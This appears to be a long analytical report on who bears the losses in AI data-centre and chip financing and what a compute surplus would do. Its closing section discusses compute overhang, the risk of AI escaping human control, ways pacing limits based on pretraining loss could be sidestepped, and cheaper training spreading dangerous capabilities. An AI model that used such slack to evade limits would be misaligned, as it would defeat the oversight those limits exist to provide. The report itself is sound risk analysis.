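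Suppose Meta no longer needs the campus in 2033, when the first lease ends. On that repayment schedule, the venture still owes about $24 billion. If the campus would sell for only $15 billion, the guarantee covers the $13 billion difference between that price and the threshold. The venture then has $28 billion, enough to repay its lenders and return the owners' original stake of about $3 billion.

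In this case Meta bears nearly the whole loss. It has paid $12.3 billion in rent and $13 billion on the guarantee for four years' use of the campus, and it also loses money on whatever chips it installed there. The $13 billion figure is probably too high, because the threshold is likely to fall as the venture repays its debt. If the threshold equaled the remaining debt, Meta would pay $9 billion on the guarantee, and the owners, mostly Blue Owl's investors, would lose their stake.

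Leaving would cost Meta about $12.3 billion, roughly the same as another four years of rent, so Meta would probably renew unless it expected the campus to keep losing value. The guarantee makes the four-year lease work like a much longer one, but Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged a payout "not probable".

The lenders lose money only if Meta can't pay, or if the campus falls in value by more than the guarantee covers. They were mostly lending to Meta, so they accepted 6.58 percent interest on a project with very little of its owners' money in it.

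### Anthropic's chips: who pays after a default

The chips are harder to finance this way, because they lose value quickly and an AI developer is less certain to pay than Meta. Epoch AI describes how lenders became willing to provide $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt.

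The debt comes in three slices, or tranches. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, backs the first two, which total $30 billion. The first, $6 billion, pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, and the second, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent. The third, $4.5 billion, has no backing and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5 percent.

If Anthropic merely doesn't need the capacity, it keeps paying for five years and its shareholders bear the loss. The guarantee matters only if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom can then take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers whatever is still owed on the first two slices, up to a reported $29 billion.

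If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, with three-fifths of every slice still outstanding, the backed lenders would be owed $18 billion and the unbacked ones $2.7 billion. The losses would depend on the resale price of the used racks.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Backed lenders lose | Unbacked lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $19 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $1.7 billion |
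| $10 billion | $8 billion | Nothing | $2.7 billion |
| $3 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | $2.7 billion |

The lower rows are more likely if efficiency caused the default. Anthropic is one of the largest users of TPUs, and a glut big enough to make it default would leave few buyers for two-year-old racks. Broadcom might do better by taking over the lease and renting out the chips itself.

Epoch AI treats the 2.75-percentage-point difference in interest rates as an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to lenders, because some of the difference reflects the backed slices being repaid first. On the $24 billion slice, that is at most $660 million a year. Broadcom benefits through equipment sales, and its exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays down the debt.

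Google also backs the leases on the buildings. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity that Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, a site TeraWulf is developing in New York, Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years, twice as long as the chip lease. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

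Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. That is probably one reason the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent interest even though a much richer company backs it.

### Neoclouds and their lenders

CoreWeave's borrowing costs show how much the customer matters to lenders. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected the rates from CoreWeave's latest quarterly report. A loan secured on the equipment that serves Meta costs CoreWeave an effective 7 percent, and the lenders generally can't pursue CoreWeave itself if the loan isn't repaid. Loans that CoreWeave guarantees cost 9 to 11 percent, or 15 percent for the oldest, from 2023. Lenders seem to trust one contract with Meta more than they trust CoreWeave's whole business, although the loans' different dates may explain some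 of the gap.

Newer chip loans give lenders some protection in case the chips lose value. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan covers 70 percent of the chips' cost and must be repaid over about four and a half years, by July 2031, while CoreWeave assumes it will use the chips for six years. SpaceX, a stronger borrower, is leasing up to $51.3 billion of chips. It pays 15 percent of the cost up front and the rest over 4.75 years, at about 8.28 percent.

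To measure that cushion, suppose CoreWeave finances a $75,000 B200, the Blackwell chip priced earlier, on its August terms. It borrows $52,500 and still owes $29,200 after two years of equal repayments. If CoreWeave then defaults and the lender rents out the chip for another four years, the lender needs an average rent of about $1.43 an hour to recover its money with 11 percent interest. The lower of the two rent readings from early December was $6.62, so rents would have to fall by 78 percent before the lender lost anything, and CoreWeave's shareholders would have lost their money long before that.

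The estimate assumes that the lender can keep the chips running. McNulty (2026) doubts this in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*. Lenders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have the right to take over its cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis and rent it out until their $5 billion is repaid. But the cluster's value depends on the staff who know how to run it, and they may leave if the company fails. The lenders would also need someone to supply the building and power. A chip that would rent for $3 an hour in a working cluster may be worth very little in a warehouse.

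Many of the lenders are private credit funds, which invest on behalf of insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. Insurers like debt with a high credit rating and steady payments, and lenders have learned to structure chip loans that offer both. On October 1, 2026, the neocloud Lambda closed a $1.0 billion loan at a fixed 6.78 percent to buy servers for two customers with strong credit (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*). Moody's rated the loan Baa1, which is investment grade, although Lambda is a young company that rents out chips.

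An insurer or pension fund that holds a Hyperion bond, a slice of Anthropic's chip debt and a loan to a neocloud may have spread its risk less than it thinks, because all three depend on demand for AI computing and on a few large tenants. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such structures can make exposures "more layered, correlated, and difficult to observe". Savers are still fairly well protected, because shareholders and guarantors lose money before they do. Savers would suffer if one of the guarantors failed, or if investors had paid investment-grade prices for debt that deserved a lower rating.

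### The credit strain of autumn 2026

Investors became more wary of these arrangements in October 2026. CoreWeave bonds issued in June at a yield of 9.675 percent were yielding about 15 percent by the middle of October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Bond yields rise when prices fall, so anyone who bought in June and sold in mid-October lost money. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported that the yield on another CoreWeave bond, issued in April, had passed 16 percent. The company's shares fell more than 15 percent in one day.

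Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 1,000 basis points, or 10 percent of the insured amount each year. Reuters translated that into a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. The translation rests on a guess about how much lenders would get back:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly premium ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

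If lenders would lose half their money in a default, the yearly chance of default is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent, and the chance over five years is 1 − *e*^(−5 × 0.20), or 63 percent. If the chips were nearly worthless and lenders lost 80 percent, the same premium would imply a five-year chance of 46 percent. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking on risk, so both figures probably overstate the chance of default they expect.

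Rising interest rates are a rival explanation. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found no clear trigger for the worst day, October 14, but noted that high inflation figures that morning briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30 percent. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* described a recent Federal Reserve rate increase as a strain on companies that borrow to buy chips. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally".

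Interest rates can't account for most of it. The average yield on risky corporate debt was 8.41 percent in the same week, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That was still more than six points below CoreWeave's. By the end of October 14, government bond yields had fallen back, but CoreWeave's bonds had not recovered.

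CoreWeave's own borrowing is a better explanation. It had about $50 billion of debt in October and planned to spend $35–39 billion on equipment in 2026, against expected revenue of nearly $13 billion. If it had to refinance $10 billion of debt at 15 percent instead of 10 percent, it would pay $500 million more in interest each year, equal to about a quarter of its expected 2026 loss of $2.13 billion.

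Efficiency was probably not the immediate cause. Hourly rents for Blackwell chips were still rising that autumn, so there was no glut yet, but investors seem to have worried that CoreWeave couldn't survive one.

Some people claimed that lenders had stopped financing chips altogether. Musk made the best-known version of this claim on October 25, when he wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income outside AI data centers. Feeley (2026) quotes the post and agrees with it in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* But Musk has a stake in the matter, because SpaceX competes with the neoclouds in renting out chips and cited its own $40 billion of chip debt as proof of its strength.

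The reporting supports a milder claim. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (October 1, 2026) found that banks and investors valued Nvidia's chips and the infrastructure around them at less than Nvidia did. Lenders who value the collateral lower will lend less against each chip, so borrowers must put in more of their own money. Cape Fear Advisors' list of deals also suggests that lenders had become choosier about borrowers. SpaceX signed its lease in December, but a $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore in Indonesia missed its October target for bringing in other lenders. Small neoclouds without a famous customer suffered most.

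The fall in share prices that autumn is weaker evidence about leases. It began in October, so the November election can't explain all of it. Fear of overinvestment fits the timing better, and so do higher interest rates, which reduce the value of distant profits. Chipmakers' share prices are also a poor guide to whether any particular tenant will pay its rent. The fall matters here mainly because young companies need to sell shares to raise the money that lenders no longer supply. Phillips and Peck reported a string of delayed stock market listings, including that of Firmus, an Australian data center operator backed by Nvidia.

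### Suppliers who guaranteed demand

Nvidia has gone further than Broadcom in supporting its customers. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy any of its unsold cloud capacity through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The order would help if a few buildings sat idle, but its initial value is only about an eighth of the debt CoreWeave had a year later.

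In August 2026 Nvidia made a much bigger promise, guaranteeing $105 billion of financing for PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio for OpenAI, which agreed to use only Nvidia equipment there. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The condition protects Nvidia from paying for a campus that never gets started, but not from paying for one that opens and has too few users.

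Nvidia could afford a $105 billion payout today. It earned $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, so that is less than five months of profit. But its profits come from selling chips for the same AI boom. If better algorithms left OpenAI with more computing than it could pay for, other customers would probably be cutting their orders too, and Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees while its income was shrinking. Broadcom has the same problem. Google is in a better position because it also has a large advertising business.

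These guarantees also weaken the evidence that demand is strong. When Nvidia backs a loan, the lender has less reason to ask whether the campus will find customers. Lenders then finance more data centers than they would have based on the tenants alone, and Nvidia counts the resulting chip orders as sales.

### Electricity customers

Utility customers, who never chose to invest, could also bear some of the loss. When a utility builds power plants or lines for a data center, it normally recovers the cost over decades through its customers' bills. If the data center closes early or uses much less power than it requested, regulators may let the utility charge the remaining cost to households and other businesses.

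In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators approved three gas-fired plants for Meta's Hyperion campus, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta's contract with the utility, Entergy, runs for 15 years, but gas plants can operate for 30 years or more. If Entergy recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion will remain when the contract ends. Meta can leave the buildings after four years but would still owe money for the electricity, so Entergy's other customers are protected for longer than the landlord. After 15 years, those customers depend on Meta renewing the contract or Entergy finding another buyer for the power.

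Some states now make large users commit before the utility builds anything. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved such rules for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centers larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they leave early. The rules also discourage developers from reserving power for speculative projects, because they now risk a large bill.

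A minimum bill still covers only part of the cost of equipment that lasts for decades. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on new lines for a data center and plans to recover it evenly over 30 years, or $10 million a year. If the site closes after six years, $240 million is left. Six more years of minimum payments at 85 percent of the yearly amount bring in $51 million, and the remaining $189 million falls on other customers unless an exit fee or a new user covers it. A new user would be easy to find now, but not if more efficient algorithms had created a glut of data centers, and a bankrupt tenant may not pay the minimum bill at all.

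## Whether surplus compute would create pressure to find uses for it

Long leases and minimum payments would keep some companies paying for computing they no longer needed. They could leave the chips idle, pass them to someone else or find new work for them. AI companies already do most of the things they might do with spare chips, but they started while chips were scarce, so it's hard to tell how far a surplus would push them. China is the main exception, because parts of it have already had a surplus.

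### What the next hour costs

Suppose an AI developer has signed a take-or-pay contract for 100 million chip-hours a year at $5 each, but its products and planned research need only 70 million. A new project would use 10 million hours and bring in $5 million. If the developer paid by the hour, the project would cost $50 million and managers would reject it. Under the contract, the project adds nothing to the bill, so running it leaves the developer $5 million better off.

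Using surplus chips may benefit society as well as the developer, because the chips exist whether or not anyone uses them. If an H100 costs 32 cents an hour to run, as Patel and Nishball estimate, a project that needs 10 million hours uses $3.2 million of electricity and upkeep to produce something worth $5 million. But a developer whose contract charges the same whether or not it uses the chips would also approve the project if the result were worth only $2 million, less than the running costs. The contract also gives the developer no reason to count harm to other people, such as pollution from the power plants or the risks of more capable AI.

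Not every customer with a contract gets the next hour of computing free, as the table shows for a chip with a market rent of $6.53 an hour.

| Who uses the chip | What the next hour costs them |
|---|---|
| A customer who pays by the hour | $6.53 |
| A take-or-pay buyer below its minimum, free to sublet | Up to $6.53 in lost rent |
| An owner with no outside customer | Electricity and upkeep, about $0.32 |
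| A take-or-pay buyer below its minimum, unable to sublet | Nothing |

While chips are scarce, even a company with more than it needs has a good reason not to waste them, because it can rent out the surplus. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Elon Musk warned SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offense, and that the company sidelined some of its own projects, including Grok Imagine. A glut would remove this reason to avoid waste, because a company loses no rental income by wasting hours that nobody else wants to rent.

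Businesses mostly pay for AI by usage, so they have little reason to invent work for it. That could change. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts they can't cancel, which offer lower prices in return for fixed minimum spending. A customer behind on its minimum near the end of the year would have the same incentive as the developer in the example.

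### Renting out the spare chips

The simplest use for surplus chips is to rent them to others. On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing plans for a cloud business to sell computing capacity it did not need (The News International, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*, 2026). Meta's shares rose more than 10 percent. CoreWeave's fell 10.8 percent and Nebius's fell 12.4 percent because Meta, one of their main customers, might spend less with them and compete for their other customers.

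Less than a year earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said Meta would keep any surplus and grow into it. Briefly's *5 of the biggest takeaways from Meta's Q3 earnings call* quotes him saying that in the "very worst case" Meta would have "pre-built for a couple of years" and would absorb the depreciation in the meantime. He thought building too little was the greater danger. Selling the spare capacity brings in cash sooner, and Meta may quickly have found a large customer in Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reported the talks on July 17.

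The infrastructure investor Stonepeak, in *The Adolescence of AI*, says much of Meta's AI infrastructure "sat unused by their own AI models", but sees Meta's resale plan as a sign of a maturing market, not a glut. It notes that Meta had contracted for 5 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026 alone. Stonepeak makes money from data centers, so it has a reason to prefer that reading. Still, Meta probably wouldn't have signed for that much if it expected a general glut. It seems to have owned chips that its own models didn't need but other companies' models did.

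SpaceX had a similar problem. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect the Colossus 1 site to its other data centers. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic instead. In both cases a customer already wanted the compute, so neither company had to invent a use for it.

### Handing chips back

A tenant with too many chips can also return them. In late November 2026, several outlets reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX. All of these reports rely on one note that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients that week. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, says that the note is not public, that neither company had confirmed the claim and that Anthropic's reason is unclear.

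According to the note, SpaceX was offering the H200s to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That was 23 percent below the market rate of $6.53 for completed H200 rentals on November 24, as measured by the index company Ornn. SpaceX also cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its biggest customers pay. Rents fell across the wider market too. By November 24, according to Ornn, they were 16 percent below their November peak for the H200 and 24 percent below their mid-October peak for the B300.

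EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's claim that SpaceX's average rent was going up because rents were rising for tightly connected clusters, though they were falling for groups of up to about 5,000 chips. That is compatible with the price cuts in the note, which were for small clusters.

The two companies disagree more directly about whether Anthropic will keep renting from SpaceX. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the lease would not run past mid-2027. Musk then said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting, and on a much larger scale, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Anthropic supplied almost a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, so Musk has a strong interest in reassuring investors.

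Anthropic may have a reason to return chips to SpaceX first, because it can leave those contracts on 90 days' notice once their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, unlike its take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by October the SpaceX agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion and would cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month from December.

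The minimum payments on those three contracts average about $34 billion a year over their terms, while SpaceX would cost about $37 billion. If Anthropic had more computing than it needed, it could save the full rent by moving work away from SpaceX, but it would owe the other three their minimums whether or not it used their computing. So it would make sense to return chips to SpaceX even if they were better than the others. This is an inference from the contract terms, and Anthropic may instead be replacing old chips with newer ones.

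SpaceX has to find tenants quickly because most of its leases are short and a wave of new Nvidia chips will arrive in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited by Parekh. JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. An owner in that position lowers the rent until a customer finds a use for the chips. At $5 an hour, customers can run jobs worth between $5 and $6.53 an hour that were too expensive before.

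### China's idle data centers

China has already had data centers without enough customers. MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* (2025) reports that companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. It cites Chinese media estimates that up to 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent of a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or roughly $1.80 an hour per chip.

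Even that rent was several times the cost of running the chip, so high prices can't fully explain why the machines stood idle. Many sites were in remote regions with cheap electricity, which suited training large models. Once DeepSeek and others gave away strong models, companies were less interested in training their own and needed chips close to their users to answer requests quickly. Some developers had never been very interested in AI and had built data centers to get subsidized electricity or favorable loans.

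The state then tried to resell the unused capacity. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the industry ministry was working with China's three big telecom companies to link data centers into one network, so that customers anywhere could rent spare machines. People in the industry estimated that only 20 to 30 percent of the sites' capacity was in use. The government aims to connect public computing capacity nationwide by 2028. This is difficult because distant sites respond too slowly for some work, and because the centers use different makes of chip, so a program written for Nvidia's chips may need rewriting to run on Huawei's.

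China's surplus of computing capacity is the best evidence that a surplus creates pressure to find uses, because the government took on the job of finding them. It also suggests that the pressure may not achieve much. Chinese AI companies kept renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia while much of the capacity at home lacked customers. New US rules began to close off that option in late 2026. Subsidies and poor planning also contributed more to the surplus than efficient algorithms did, although free models were part of the cause.

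### Free products and government work

A company with spare chips could give away more AI and pay for it with advertising. If an answer takes a cent's worth of chip time at market rents, an advertisement that earns a tenth of a cent loses money. If the chip would otherwise sit idle and electricity is a small part of the cost, the same advertisement may be profitable.

Free and ad-funded products already exist. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, but it was short of computing then and used them to pay for chips rather than to fill idle ones. Meta is more likely to need uses for surplus computing. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that he planned to make Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, ten times as efficient in its use of computing within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). If Meta succeeds and people use Muse only four times as much, it will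 need 60 percent fewer chips for it. Meta would then have a strong reason to put the agent into more of its apps, sell the capacity or do both, though this is still conjecture.

Governments are another possible customer. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The companies were short of chips that summer, so they were probably trying to win long-term customers rather than use up spare capacity. The military pays more. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even at their maximum value, these contracts total about 1 percent of what Anthropic alone owes, mostly for computing, in the 12 months after September 2026. Military demand would have to grow enormously to fill a surplus of data centers, and there is little public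 evidence that companies have sought defense work to fill one.

### Research, and the loop back to efficiency

Research is the easiest use for an AI developer's surplus compute, because it needs no customer. Mark Zuckerberg said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024, for example, that Meta ordered chips in 2022 for its short-video service, Reels, then doubled the order without knowing what the rest would be for. Meta later used the extra capacity to train its Llama language models.

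Research already takes most of the computing at some companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. Zinner puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9.0 billion, which would leave $6.6 billion for research. By these estimates, Anthropic spent roughly three to four times as much on research as on serving customers.

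Spare computing could then feed on itself:

1. Better algorithms cut the computing a company needs to serve its customers.
2. The company uses the freed chips for experiments.
3. Some of the experiments find further ways to save computing.
4. The company needs even fewer chips to serve the same customers, and the surplus grows unless they ask for more.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how strong this loop is. If efficiency tripled and customers wanted no more than before, serving them would cost $0.8 billion instead of $2.4 billion. Moving the $1.6 billion saved into research would raise that budget by 16 to 24 percent, depending on which figure for research spending is right. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If research effort consisted only of computing, the extra spending would make AI 18 to 26 percent more efficient.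 This second round would free less than $0.2 billion, so the loop would almost stop.

The loop fades because serving customers is too small a part of the total. The stronger loop that Tadepalli modeled, in which the same chips run ever more automated researchers, doesn't depend on a surplus, but a surplus would help it by easing any shortage of chips for experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will give research as many chips as it can, whether or not there is a surplus.

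A surplus at Anthropic might therefore never appear as idle chips, because the machines would be running experiments that bring in no money yet. It would show up in the company's accounts instead. The efficiency gains would also spread as rivals copied the methods or trained small models on the output of better ones, so customers of data center owners who did no research would need less computing.

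A developer struggling to make its minimum payments would probably rent out its surplus chips before using them for research. Under a take-or-pay contract, running an experiment on a chip costs nothing extra, but it doesn't help pay the bill, whereas subletting the chip does, even at a dollar an hour. Rich companies can afford to choose research instead.

### Canceling instead

Companies may respond to a surplus by ordering less, as Microsoft did in early 2025. In March, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the US and Europe over the previous six months. They thought it had more capacity coming than it expected to need. In April, Microsoft paused a $1 billion project in Ohio.

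TD Cowen found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the projects Microsoft dropped. By October 2025 Microsoft was telling investors that it expected to be short of computing capacity until at least the middle of 2026, and its off-balance-sheet lease commitments then more than tripled in a year. After this experience, managers may hesitate to cancel projects next time and may hold on to chips they have no immediate use for.

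China's cancellations were more clearly a response to a surplus. Reuters counted more than 100 canceled projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in 2023. Heatmap counted $260 billion of American projects canceled in 2026, but local opposition probably stopped many of them. MacCarthy and Klaus welcome that opposition, citing Kedrosky's remark that it "might save them from themselves". They also cite an estimate that 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause.

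MacCarthy and Klaus expect that a shortage of data centers would calm the race to train larger models. If they are right, a glut would prolong the race by making training cheaper.

Customers are already cutting less valuable uses of AI. MacCarthy and Klaus report that Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineering employees from advanced AI tools because of worries about risk, expense and productivity. A company whose contract requires a minimum payment would save nothing from such a ban until the contract ended.

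The pressure to find uses for surplus compute would fall mostly on companies whose chips had already arrived or that still owed years of minimum payments, because future orders are easier to cut than signed contracts. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman had said chipmakers were projecting more chips than OpenAI expected to use. If OpenAI orders fewer, the chipmakers could make fewer or sell them to someone else, and no data center operator would have to find uses for them.

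## What surplus compute would mean for safety and the spread of dangerous capabilities

When owners can't find customers for their chips, other people can rent them cheaply, buy them or hold them for later use. That matters for the risks that AI could help attackers, escape human control or reach the public before its developers have tested it properly. There has not yet been a large surplus of AI chips outside China, so the arguments about safety rest mostly on reasoning. Researchers have measured only parts of the problem, such as how fast training costs fall.

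### Idle chips and sudden jumps

A compute overhang is installed compute well beyond what current AI systems use, which a new method could draw on quickly. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented an early version of the idea in a 2010 talk. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarizes the argument, which depends on whether hardware or software is the last thing missing for very advanced AI.

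If software is the last thing missing for human-level AI, computers will have kept improving for years while researchers looked for the right method, and whoever finds it can run a great many copies at once. Sandberg called the spare machines a "hardware overhang". A sudden jump would leave most societies unprepared, with little time to make the AI safe and strong incentives to cut corners. If hardware is the last thing missing, the first human-level AI will need almost all the computing its builders can afford, so they can run few copies, and later progress can go only as fast as factories make chips.

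Stranded data centers could have the same effect. For example, a developer might rent a tenth of the world's AI chips while half of all chips are idle, then discover a method that lets each chip run three times as many AI agents. It could triple its agents on the chips it already rents. If no chips were idle, it would have to outbid other tenants or wait about two years for a new site to go further. With half of them idle, it could rent those too, which would give it six times as many chips and let it run 18 times as many agents, perhaps within weeks.

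According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, there is an overhang to the extent that leading AI companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. Chips already in use can contribute to an overhang, because a company can pause its experiments and use the same chips for a new method. Anthropic spends several times as much on computing for research as on computing for its customers, so it already has a large reserve to redirect, and a glut would add to the existing overhang.

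#### The case for keeping chips busy

Some people have argued that AI companies should advance quickly. If the most capable AI systems always use a large share of the world's computing power, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of them, and people have time to adapt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument in 2023 to explain why his company was moving fast. By the same reasoning, a rebound in demand that fills the data centers is safer than a surplus of computing power.

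Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the argument for racing ahead in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* They think AI is likely to become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it. They argue that an AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to find much better algorithms, and so create its own overhang. There is plenty of room for better algorithms, since a modern data center uses as much power as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

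They also point out that training a model can take far more computing than running it. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs eight to run, it can run 12,500 copies as soon as training ends, even if every chip in the world was in use the day before. Finally, they object that building more capable AI sooner doesn't by itself teach people how to make it safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's argument hollow because he then rushed to build far more hardware. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar criticism in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, arguing that Altman's own reasoning implies that a larger supply of compute makes the arrival of human-level AI more dangerous. This is a good argument against using the overhang to defend a building boom, but it doesn't show that an overhang is harmless.

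#### How large the overhang would be

A glut would also slow the production of new chips, which would limit the overhang. Installed compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so two more years at that rate would multiply it by 6.3. If a slump cut growth to 1.3-fold a year, installed compute would reach only 1.7 times today's level over the same period.

| After two years | Developer's tenth of all chips | Idle half | Most the developer could gather |
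|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues, all chips busy | 0.6 | None | 0.6 |
| Slump, chipmakers cut back | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Glut, chipmakers keep building | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The figures are multiples of all the AI compute installed today. In the slump, the developer could end up with only about 1.6 times as much compute as in the boom, but most of it would arrive at once instead of over two years. The last row is the dangerous case, in which factories keep shipping chips that the market doesn't need. Contracts signed years ahead make that possible for a while. The growth rates in a slump are guesses, and nobody has observed an overhang of this kind in AI.

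A deliberate slowdown could also produce an overhang. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the loss of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

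Limits on loss would not restrict the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code and solve problems, because loss does not depend on that stage. A company that had reached the limit could put all its spare chips into it. The limits would therefore work better while compute is scarce. When a limit was lifted, spare chips would also help companies catch up quickly to where they would have been without it. AI researchers disagree about whether companies would catch up fully or just resume the old pace.

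### Who could train a dangerous model

A surplus would also let more people train capable models. The clearest account of how this works is Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They split training into two steps. A sum of money *i* buys a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and those operations produce a model with a certain performance:

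performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, and better chips raise *f*ₕ. A glut also raises *f*ₕ, because the same money rents more hours on the same chips.

Any of these changes has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the companies that spend the most can develop capabilities no one had before. When a capability first becomes possible, only the biggest spenders have it. A few years later, smaller companies can train a model that has it, and eventually individuals can too, but by then the biggest spenders have more capable models.

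The access effect is well supported by data. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The claim that leaders stay ahead comes from the model, in which everyone at first benefits equally from the gains and keeps their spending constant from year to year. Pilz and colleagues then relax those assumptions. Leaders have been raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows if performance on a task nears a ceiling, because followers can catch up when there is little left to improve.

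When leading AI developers gain a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, the delay before everyone else gains it is important because it gives governments and companies time to build defenses. A glut of computing power would shorten that delay.

#### What 10^25 operations cost

A training run of 10^25 operations shows by how much. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to need that many, and reportedly cost up to $100 million. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If the run keeps the chips 40 percent busy on average, it takes

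10^25 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

At the $2.74 an hour that customers paid on completed rentals in October 2026, that comes to $19 million. In a severe glut, with H100s at $0.50 an hour, it would cost $3.5 million. Rents could not stay much below $0.50, because that is not far above the chip's running costs.

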